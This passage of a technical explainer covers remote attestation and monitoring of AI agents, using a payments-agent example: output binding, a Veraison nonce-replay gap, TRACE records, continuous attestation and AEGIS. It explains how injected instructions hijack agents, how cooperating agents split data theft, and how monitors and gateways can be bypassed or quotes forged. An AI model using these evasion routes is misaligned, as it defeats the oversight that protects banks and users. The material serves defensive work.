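The binding also does not let the bank reproduce what the model did. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same invoice could lead to a different proposal on a second run. Sokolov notes that repeating a run exactly would require recording the state of the random number generator and fixing the numerical software, because parallel processors can round sums differently. This matters less for payments, because the bank can rerun the policy check on the recorded account and amount, and a policy engine without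 a language model gives the same answer every time.

### Two verdicts for one action

Sokolov gives each action two separate verdicts. The authorisation verdict depends on the AEP and the policy:

- **Authorised:** the action had valid approval when the agent took it.
- **Unauthorised:** the approval was missing, invalid or revoked.
- **Indeterminate:** the AEP is too incomplete or ambiguous to tell.

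The platform verdict depends on the quote:

- **Attested:** the measurements match the reference values.
- **Contested:** the measurements do not match.
- **Expired:** the quote is too old, or a key or reference value it relies on has lapsed.

The AEP for the payment of 1,840 euros lists an approved account, an amount under the limit and the policy engine's approval, so the payment is Authorised. The quote has a valid signature and the right nonce, but the policy engine's measurement is not the one the bank expected, so the platform is Contested. Sokolov treats this combination as the most important failure because it can't be detected from the log alone.

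The bank can now place little trust in the approval, because it cannot identify the program that issued it. The same evidence could come from a contractor who altered the engine to approve the contractor's own account, or from one who installed a security update before the bank approved the new measurement. If the payment is still pending, the bank should hold it and find out what changed. In a later dispute, the bank can compare the measurement with those of published releases and check the account against the payee list in force that day.

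With a single pass-or-fail result, the bank could not tell where the problem was. If the payment were marked Unauthorised and the platform Attested, the bank would have no reason to suspect the machine and would ask the company why the payment went ahead without valid approval.

The platform verdicts roughly follow a draft standard for attestation results, which has four ratings. Sokolov maps "affirming" to Attested, and both "warning" and "contraindicated" to Contested. The fourth rating, "none", means the verifier reached no conclusion, and no platform verdict corresponds to it. A bank using the scheme would need to add one, or at least avoid treating "none" as a pass.

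### Four cases on an emulated TPM

Sokolov tested the protocol with swtpm, a program that emulates a TPM in software. One register held a digest standing in for the AI model's hash.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Expected measurements and a fresh nonce | Attested |
| A different digest in the model's register | Contested |
| An old quote replayed against a new nonce | Expired |
| A forged outcome presented with a valid quote | Rejected before any verdict |

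The results show that the protocol can distinguish these cases, but not that a real machine would resist a dishonest operator. Anyone who controls the computer running an emulated TPM can access its keys. The minimal verifier also did not check whether the signing key belonged to a genuine TPM. Sokolov wrote the AEP so that the action was authorised, which meant the tests exercised only the platform verdict. They also didn't measure a real model.

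### Replayed evidence in Veraison

In a follow-up, *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, Sokolov replaced the minimal verifier with Veraison, an open-source verifier that follows the RATS architecture. This time Sokolov put the outcome's hash in register 4 of the emulated TPM, and the quote's data field held only the nonce.

Veraison compared a combined hash of registers 1 to 4 with a reference value. It rated the unaltered evidence "affirming". When Sokolov substituted a different outcome or changed one byte of the signed data, Veraison gave an overall rating of "contraindicated". For the changed byte, it also reported that it could not verify the signature.

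Putting the outcome in a register makes the reference value depend on the outcome, so somebody has to register the expected outcome before Veraison can recognise it. Sokolov's test script both recorded the outcome and registered the matching reference value. An agent that made 200 payments a day would need 200 reference values, and a contractor allowed to supply them could choose ones that matched false records. The original method avoids this problem because the bank can calculate $q$ directly from the AEP.

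The more serious problem concerned the nonce, which Veraison issues for each session and the TPM includes in the quote. The Veraison component that Sokolov tested, which appraises TPM evidence, checked only the signature and the registers, not whether the nonce in the quote matched the session's. According to Sokolov's reading of the code, Veraison's other TPM component had the same gap. Three components for other hardware, including AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA, did compare the nonces.

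The gap was easy to overlook because Veraison copied the session's nonce into its signed result. A bank that found its own nonce there could reasonably conclude that the quote was fresh, although nothing had connected the nonce to the quote.

The contractor could therefore alter the policy engine, replay the evidence for an earlier payment and still receive an "affirming" result. The contractor can't attach a new outcome to the old quote, because the quote covers the original outcome. But if the outcome has no unique payment number, the old evidence could appear to support a second payment of the same amount to the same supplier.

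Sokolov's fix adds one line of code that passes the quote's nonce to Veraison's appraisal rules, and a short rule that compares it with the session's nonce. With both in place, Veraison rated the same evidence "affirming" in its original session and "contraindicated" in a new one. The test TPM was still emulated, but this does not affect the finding because the missing check was in the verifier.

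Under the fix, stale evidence and altered evidence both get the overall rating "contraindicated". A bank that applied Sokolov's mapping to this rating alone would label the replay Contested instead of Expired. To tell the two kinds of evidence apart, the bank would have to compare the nonces itself or read the more detailed ratings, which the new rule leaves unchanged.

Sokolov reported the gap to Veraison's developers on 28 June 2026. On 10 July a contributor proposed a code change that passes the nonce to the appraisal rules and adds tests for replayed evidence, and a maintainer approved it. The change does not include the rule that compares the nonces, so organisations using Veraison still need to add one.

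Work on standard formats for such records is at an early stage. Sokolov (2026) proposes the AEP design in *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures*, an individual draft submitted to the IETF. Another draft, *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), covers records of whole agent conversations and also uses RATS for evidence of how they were recorded.

### What a TRACE record contains

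TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, is a more detailed format. On 25 August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, had contributed the specification, which it developed with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The foundation reported nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, although downloads don't show how many organisations rely on the records. The announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) later learned that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mention of the coalition from their statements.

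The format takes the roles of attester, verifier and relying party from RATS, and its envelope from the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), a standard format for claims about a device or its software. Each record can be registered through SCITT, a draft architecture for append-only public logs, so that others can later check that nobody has replaced it.

AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1*, published by the open-source project that maintains the format, gives an example record for a payments agent. Its main fields are:

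| Field | Contents | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| `runtime` | Type of TEE and its measurement | Processor |
| `policy` | Hash and version of the rules, and whether they can block calls | Attested software |
| `tool_transcript` | Number of tool calls and a hash of their log | Attested software |
| `data_class` | A label such as "confidential" | Attested software |
| `model` | Provider, version and hash of the weights | Attested software or the model's provider |
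| `subject` | Identity of the agent | The organisation's identity system |
| `build_provenance` | How the software was built | Build service |
| `appraisal` | Conclusion about the hardware evidence | Verifier |
| `transparency` | Address of the record's entry in a public log | Log |
| `cnf` | Public key for checking the record's signature | Attested software |

The `model` field shows why the source matters. The example names a Claude model and gives a hash of its weights. Anthropic does not publish those weights, so a contractor calling the model over the Internet cannot compute the hash and would have to get it from the provider. An attestation quote from the contractor's machine would not show which model had answered.

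### Who signs the claims

AgenTrust also publishes *cMCP (Confidential MCP)*, a gateway that produces these records and can run in a TEE between an agent and its MCP tools. The gateway checks each call against rules written in the Cedar language, then allows it, blocks it or removes part of the content. It adds the call and the decision to a hash-chained log. By default, it produces one signed record at the end of each session.

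The two most important signatures are the processor's on the quote and the gateway's on the record. AgenTrust says that the gateway's key never leaves the TEE, and the bank has to confirm that the quote covers this key. Without this check, the contractor could copy a genuine measurement into a record and sign it with its own key. The conclusion in the `appraisal` field comes from the verifier, so the bank needs either to have the verifier's signature on it or to check the quote itself.

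At startup, the gateway hashes its own installed code, the policy and the configuration, and places the digest in the quote's data field, whose contents the processor does not check. The *cMCP* page from June 2026 mentions only the policy's hash, so the later version covers more. But the digest cannot prove that the gateway is genuine, because an altered gateway could report the approved digest. The launch measurement must therefore cover the gateway too, for example by including the file system that contains it. If the measurement stops at the kernel, as ANSSI warns it often does, the bank has to rely on the gateway's own report of which code and policy it loaded.

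The choice of hardware also affects what the record proves. The gateway can use a TPM instead of a TEE, and its automatic search tries a TPM before it looks directly for SEV-SNP or TDX. Siddique (2026), who leads TRACE at OPAQUE, writes in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* that the project had tested its SEV-SNP and TDX verification on evidence from real hardware, but not yet its TPM verification. A TPM does not provide the isolation of a TEE, so a bank that needs that isolation should check the `runtime` field and refuse records that rely on a TPM alone.

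Developers can use software mode to try the gateway without special hardware. The gateway still signs its records in this mode, but the signatures prove no more than those on an ordinary log. The June version could fall back to software mode automatically when it found no suitable hardware. The later version will not start without such hardware unless the operator has explicitly chosen software mode.

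The gateway treats its attestation as valid for 24 hours by default, whereas evidence in ACLE-MCP could expire within milliseconds. The gateway does request a new attestation when the policy changes. The example TRACE record has a timestamp but no nonce from the relying party. The timestamp is from June 2025, a year before the date in the record's log address, so a verifier that enforced an age limit would reject it. For a payment, the bank could supply a nonce and require a new quote that covers it.

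### Loaded, evaluated and complete

A record might support three claims about the disputed payment, which rest on very different evidence: that the gateway had loaded the right policy, that it evaluated the policy for this payment, and that no other payment bypassed the check.

A TRACE record can support the claim that a policy was loaded if the launch measurement covers the gateway. The bank compares the policy's hash with the hash of the rules it approved. An AEP that names a policy records only what the software reported, so it supports the claim only if the platform also measures the policy. The platform did not do this in Sokolov's tests.

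The gateway can load the right rules without applying them. In "advisory" mode, it logs a refusal but forwards the call anyway. In "silent" mode, it neither logs nor blocks anything. The policy's hash can be the same in these two modes as in enforcing mode, so the bank also has to check that the record lists the mode as enforcing.

The example record contains only a hash of the log and a count of three calls, so the bank needs the log itself to learn about a particular payment. The later version of the gateway adds a list with each call's tool, data class and decision. The list is evidence from attested software that the policy engine evaluated each call, but it gives no account numbers or amounts. If a session contains three payments, the bank can't tell which entry belongs to the disputed one. Siddique notes that operators can configure the gateway to sign a record for every call. Even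 then, the record and the payment order would need a shared identifier, such as a payment number.

AEPs are more useful for this purpose because they contain the inputs and the outcome. The bank can apply the policy to the recorded account and amount without relying on the recorded decision. This shows whether the payment complied, but not whether a policy engine checked it beforehand. KNOX's execution graph is stronger evidence of that check because it stores each check beside the call.

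Neither format can prove that every action was recorded. A hash chain reveals a deleted entry, but not a payment that never reached the recorder. A count of three payment calls includes only those that went through the gateway, and an agent with a browser could have made a fourth payment through the bank's website. Khare similarly writes, in a post about the monitoring tool AgentTrace, that process monitors cannot stop an action outside the process they own. AgenTrust lists a Linux sandbox for confining agents but describes it as experimental.

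OPAQUE (2026) said TRACE would let users prove what agents "actually did". According to Siddique, however, the gateway records only which tools the agent called through it, how the policy decided each call and which policy was loaded. It does not record what the tool server did next, though the developers plan to extend attestation to tool servers.

A contractor could also run two gateways and show the bank the records from only one. The July 2026 version of MCP makes it easier to spread an agent's calls across gateways, because it lets any server instance handle any request. Siddique points out that no single component then sees the whole interaction. A public log would make it harder to replace a record after registering it, but would not reveal a record that the contractor never submitted. In July, the project was still working on its connection to such a log.

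The bank keeps its own independent list of payments from the company's account, so it can match each payment to a record. Any payment without a record must have bypassed the gateway or lost its record. No such list exists for most other actions, such as reading a file or sending its contents to a stranger. For those actions, evidence that nothing bypassed the gateway has to come from how the system is connected. Airlock's quote provides some of this evidence because it covers the restrictions on which machines can share memory with the agent's machine.

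## Attestation after launch: continuous checks, observed behaviour and compromised hardware

A complete payment record can still mislead the bank if someone took over the software after it started. Suppose the contractor's payment policy engine starts on Monday, and on Thursday a malformed invoice triggers a bug that lets an attacker write to the engine's memory. As in Omega, a new quote would still match the reference values, because it would contain the launch measurements from Monday.

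The attacker could use this access to load a new program, which would leave a trace on a machine that hashes each file before running it. Rewriting the engine's instructions in memory would leave no such trace, but a monitor that hashed that memory again could detect the change. The attacker could also change only the stored limit, from 5,000 euros to 500,000. Hashing the code again would not detect this, and the change would show up only in the payments.

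### Hashing again and watching behaviour

Hashing the code again shows whether it is still the approved version. Watching which files a program opens and which servers it contacts can show that approved code is doing something it shouldn't. Monitoring behaviour matters especially for AI agents, because an injected instruction can change an agent's actions without changing its code or its model's weights.

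Both methods miss some attacks, and *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) describes several. A monitor can hash the kernel's table of system calls every minute to detect an intruder who redirects one of them. But Linux also has tracing features that can redirect a kernel function without altering the table, so the monitor has to check for that separately. Behavioural monitoring misses an attacker who stays within the program's usual pattern, for example by hiding data in traffic to a permitted server.

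### The framework hosted by MITRE

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, developed the framework with two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary. MITRE (2026) also lists the University of Kansas as a collaborator. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject, and Invary sells the kind of kernel monitoring that the most thorough checks require.

MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* is a public review draft, version 0.9.6, with comments due by 31 August 2026. The group plans open-source software but has not yet tested the proposed defences on a reference implementation, according to MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026). The framework therefore has no detection rates or measured delays.

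It divides the evidence into three layers:

| Layer | What it checks | When | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Genuine TEE, firmware version, debugging switched off | Mainly at startup | Pass, fail |
| Image | Hashes and signatures of the kernel, containers and configuration | At startup and when containers change | Pass, fail |
| Runtime | Kernel structures, new programs, network connections, patterns of system calls | Every 60 seconds by default | Pass, alert, fail |

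If any layer fails, the whole machine fails. An alert notifies the relying party but leaves the machine trusted, so operators can adjust a behavioural profile before enforcing it.

For AI systems, the image layer includes a hash of the guardrail's configuration, which for the invoice agent would be the payment rules. Spina and colleagues recommend putting these rules in a separate file so that a verifier can recognise them. The machine hashes the file at loading, so the hash would not reveal Thursday's in-memory change to the limit. The runtime layer would probably not detect it either, because the engine would still contact the same bank. The draft explicitly excludes attacks that change only a program's data.

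The appraiser, the program that judges the evidence, runs inside the TEE or next to it. This keeps the raw evidence private and avoids having to send out kernel memory every minute, which would be impractical because the appraiser may have to read gigabytes of it. But if the appraiser is an ordinary container beside the agent, an attacker who controls their shared kernel can tamper with what it reads. The draft also allows the appraiser to run at a higher hardware privilege level, like the monitor in Omega's design. The bank should find out which arrangement the contractor uses before relying on a "pass".

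### Timing and response to failure

An attacker who acts just after a runtime check has up to 60 seconds before the next one. If reports stop arriving, a "dead man's switch" declares a failure after twice the interval, or two minutes by default. A payment takes far less time than either. Spina and colleagues also want relying parties to be able to request an immediate check, which the bank could do before approving a large transfer.

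When a machine fails, the key service withdraws its keys and the relying party stops trusting it. Spina and colleagues recommend replacing the machine instead of repairing it. The replacement must pass a full round of attestation and inherits none of the old machine's permissions. A reboot also starts a new session with no inherited trust.

Withdrawing a key at the key service does not erase a copy an attacker has taken. MITRE acknowledges that a compromised program may keep using a credential until it expires or someone revokes it. For credentials that identify one service to another, the draft suggests a lifetime of at most two to three times the checking interval, or two to three minutes by default. ACLE-MCP's single-use leases would give an attacker even less to reuse. The bank should also cancel the payment credential, since the contractor may withdraw the key too late.

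### Whether to trust the cloud provider

Hardware evidence can reach the bank by three routes, which Spina and colleagues call trust anchor types:

- **Silicon-rooted:** the bank checks the processor's signature against the manufacturer's public root certificate, with no online service in between.
- **Provider-mediated:** the cloud provider checks the hardware's report, then usually issues its own signed token.
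- **Vendor-service-mediated:** an online service run by the hardware manufacturer checks the report and issues a token.

With either kind of token, the bank also has to trust whoever runs the service. For example, a government could pressure a cloud provider into issuing a passing token for a machine whose evidence would fail.

The framework lets each relying party choose which routes to accept. Cloud customers will typically accept all three, while end users, who did not choose the provider, will typically accept only silicon-rooted evidence. The bank is in a similar position to an end user because the contractor chose the cloud.

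But a bank that insisted on silicon-rooted evidence would have trouble with GPUs. MITRE's *Annex B Provider Attestation Service Architecture* (2026) reports that managed cloud services do not yet offer such evidence for them. The bank could do without GPU evidence if the policy engine ran on the main processor and checked every payment the model proposed. A regulator who wanted proof of which model had run would find the lack of GPU evidence harder to accept.

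The bank still depends on the provider even when it refuses the provider's tokens, because the threat model leaves protection against physical attacks to the provider's own security controls.

### AEGIS: checking an agent's actions against its job

AEGIS, a system by Li and colleagues, observes what agents do on supercomputers and ties signed constraint profiles to job numbers. An agent there usually has all of its user's permissions. If the user belongs to three projects, an agent working on one can also read the data of the other two. If an attacker hides an instruction in the header of a shared data file, the agent may then send confidential data out over its encrypted connection to a language model, a connection the site has to permit.

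AEGIS works in five steps:

1. It creates a constraint profile for the job. The user can write the profile or start from a template, or a language model can infer it from the task description. The profile limits files, data volumes, network destinations, tools, running time and sharing with other agents.
2. Small monitoring programs in the Linux kernel, which use a feature called eBPF, record when the agent opens, reads or writes files, makes connections, sends data or starts programs.
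3. Every second by default, a collector on the agent's machine signs a bundle containing the access log, data counts and a hash of the process's state.
4. A central verifier compares the bundle with the profile and rates any violation.
5. Slurm, the program that schedules the supercomputer's jobs, responds according to the rating. It can slow the job, cut off shared storage, suspend the job, or end it and revoke its credentials.

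If a language model infers an overly broad profile, harmful actions would look compliant. Li and colleagues recommend human review where security matters most.

### Finding agents that work together

Two hijacked agents can divide a theft between them. One copies confidential data to a shared folder, and the other picks it up and sends it out. Each agent's actions may look harmless alone, so the verifier keeps a graph of file and network accesses across the whole supercomputer. It raises an alert when agent $A$ writes to a path $p$ and a different agent $B$ reads from it soon afterwards:

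$$\text{write}(A,p,t_1)\ \wedge\ \text{read}(B,p,t_2)\ \wedge\ 0 < t_2-t_1 \le w$$

The operator sets the time window $w$. A longer window would catch attackers who wait longer but could also flag more coincidences. Tether's confidentiality labels would not depend on the window, but they follow data only on one machine.

### What Li and colleagues tested

The team ran AEGIS on a 256-core server with four kinds of attack. These used a poisoned shared file, a poisoned temporary folder, a compromised tool and a pair of cooperating agents. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, and also at every checking interval the team tried:

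| Interval between bundles | Median time to detection | Verifier's processor overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.05 s | 0.439% |
| 1 s | 0.5 s | 0.039% |
| 10 s | 5 s | 0.0039% |

Detection took half the interval because the researchers launched each attack halfway through an interval. An attack launched just after a bundle would have gone undetected for almost twice as long. At the one-second setting, the agents sent a median of 50 to 519 bytes before detection, depending on the attack. But these were small test messages, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second could carry more than a gigabyte in a second.

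The researchers also replayed the attacks in a controlled simulation to compare AEGIS with simpler defences. AEGIS caught all four attacks. Network monitoring, file auditing and a strict sandbox caught two each, and a system that analysed each agent separately caught none. Removing any one of four specialised checks from AEGIS let one attack through. One of these checks, which looks for known injection phrases, is off by default, so the default settings would catch three of the four simulated attacks.

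AEGIS raised no false alarms on six ordinary workflows, but these contained only 42 actions. In stress tests that only opened or read files, monitoring slowed those operations by 24% and 28%. In simulations of mixed workloads, the overhead was 1.1% with 10 agents and 4% with 500.

Detecting a violation within a second may keep most of a large dataset from leaking, but it may be too late to stop an individual payment. The invoice agent would still need a policy engine that blocks bad payments before they are made. AEGIS would be more useful for detecting other problems, such as an agent reading another customer's invoices.

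### Which parts of AEGIS rest on hardware

In AEGIS, "attestation" means signed reports of behaviour, and none of the evidence comes from a TPM or TEE. Li and colleagues assume that the kernel, collector and scheduler are trustworthy. That assumption is reasonable for a university that runs its own supercomputer and worries about hijacked agents, but it would not satisfy the bank, because the contractor could replace the collector with one that always reported good behaviour.

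Hardware attestation could supply the missing evidence. The contractor could run the agent in a confidential virtual machine whose measurements covered the kernel, the eBPF programs and the collector. It could also put the collector's public key in the quote. The bank would then know which software had signed the reports. The collector would also need protection from the agent, of the kind Omega's privilege levels provide.

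### When the hardware itself fails

All these arrangements depend on the signing key inside the processor. Researchers have published several physical attacks that defeat confidential computing on current servers. The latest, disclosed in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), can forge attestation evidence on Intel TDX.

Intel and AMD acknowledged the findings but said attacks requiring physical access fall outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. The researchers said a simple software patch would not be feasible. The manufacturers had taken the same position on earlier research. Intel left its previous statement unchanged in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD announced no plans for mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments...* (2025).

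AMD has sometimes done more than its threat model requires. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), it offered firmware updates for a different flaw that also needed physical access, and described them as an extra layer of defence.

Vendors handle flaws that an attacker can exploit through software more conventionally, by patching them. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes a flaw that a server's administrator could use to compromise a protected virtual machine. AMD fixed it in firmware and, for most of the affected processors, published the minimum version that a verifier should require. If the verifier requires that version, a machine without the update fails attestation until its operator installs it.

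This method doesn't work against someone who can forge quotes, because the forger can fill in the required version number. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a forged TDX quote that received Intel's highest rating, "UpToDate", despite its nonsensical measurements. A verifier with reference values would have rejected those measurements, but a forger could have copied the correct ones.

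Hardware improvements will take time. Intel plans better attestation for TDX but has given no date, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. AMD is adding tamper sensors to some specialised chips, with samples due in the second half of 2027, according to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*. Those chips are not the server processors that run confidential virtual machines.

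### What a forged quote takes away

If the contractor can forge quotes, it can run any software and sign the measurements the bank expects, so the bank has no remote proof of what is running. A nonce doesn't help, even if the verifier checks it correctly (Veraison's TPM component did not), because the contractor can sign a new quote for every nonce. Output binding doesn't help either, since the contractor can put the hash of a false record in the quote. Continuous attestation would only require the contractor to forge a quote for each check.

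Forged quotes also put secrets at risk. If the bank releases its payment credential to any machine whose quote passes verification, the contractor could use a forged quote to obtain it. The contractor could then pay any account without going through a policy engine.

If, however, the contractor is honest and the attacker has only sent a malicious invoice, the hijacked agent can't extract a key from the server, and the policy engine still refuses to pay an unlisted account. This protection requires complete mediation, a sound engine and software isolation that keeps the agent away from both, but the bank doesn't need to be able to verify any of them remotely.

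A published physical attack is therefore a much bigger problem for the bank than for a company that runs the same agent on its own guarded servers. The company knows which policy engine it installed, while the bank has only the contractor's word and a quote the contractor might have forged.

### Revocation and its limits

A verifier can refuse quotes from a key that the manufacturer has revoked. In OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, a standard for releasing encrypted AI models only to approved machines, a broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness of the evidence before releasing a decryption key. But Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) points out that a valid signature looks the same whether the authorised hardware or a thief produced it. Revocation therefore helps only after somebody discovers that the key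 was stolen.

Revocation also works better for one stolen key than for a weakness in a whole generation of processors. If the manufacturer revoked every key in that generation, honest customers' machines would fail attestation too. If it revoked only the keys known to be stolen, an attacker could extract another.

After a confirmed theft, the bank would need to reject the affected key, issue a new payment credential and require attestation from different hardware. It would also have to reconsider old records, because someone holding the key can sign a false quote today and date it last month, so the bank can't rely on the date alone. Records that an independent service stored before the theft, as in Airlock's ledger, are more useful.

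### Physical custody

Since the manufacturers exclude physical attacks, the bank needs another reason to believe nobody has tampered with the server. A guarded data centre provides one, but a quote that identifies the software doesn't show which building the server is in. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported a related weakness in attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could redirect a client from a legitimate server to a compromised one without the client noticing. Researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this.

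The cloud provider could give the bank a signed list of the processors in its data centres, and the bank could accept quotes only from those processors. A contractor who extracted a key from a server in its own office would then fail the check. The list would not stop a data centre employee from attacking a listed server, and the bank would again be relying on the provider's word.

### More than one trust anchor

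Requiring evidence from two independent sources can reduce the damage when one fails. Suppose each has a 1% chance of compromise. If the bank requires both, an attacker succeeds with probability

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$$

or 0.01%. If the bank accepts either one, the probability is

$$1-(1-0.01)^2 = 0.0199$$

or about 2%, twice the risk of using a single source. MITRE suggests silicon-rooted evidence as a fallback when a provider's verification service stops working. This improves availability, but it does not protect the bank from a service that is running and issuing false tokens.

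The calculation also assumes that the sources fail independently. According to researchers quoted by SecurityWeek, NVIDIA's confidential GPUs rely on the confidential virtual machine as a trust anchor. An attack on a server's processor can therefore defeat the GPU's attestation too, even if the two chips come from different manufacturers. The same intruder could also reach a TPM in that server.

Two policy engines would be more independent if they ran on processors from different manufacturers, in data centres owned by different companies. The bank could require both engines to approve each payment, so a forger would have to compromise hardware in both places. If the engines ran the same code, they would still share any bugs in it.

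For payments, the bank can also apply the 5,000-euro limit and the payee list on its own computers. That check would need no attestation from the contractor and would still work even if the contractor's hardware failed completely. It would not cover actions the bank never sees.
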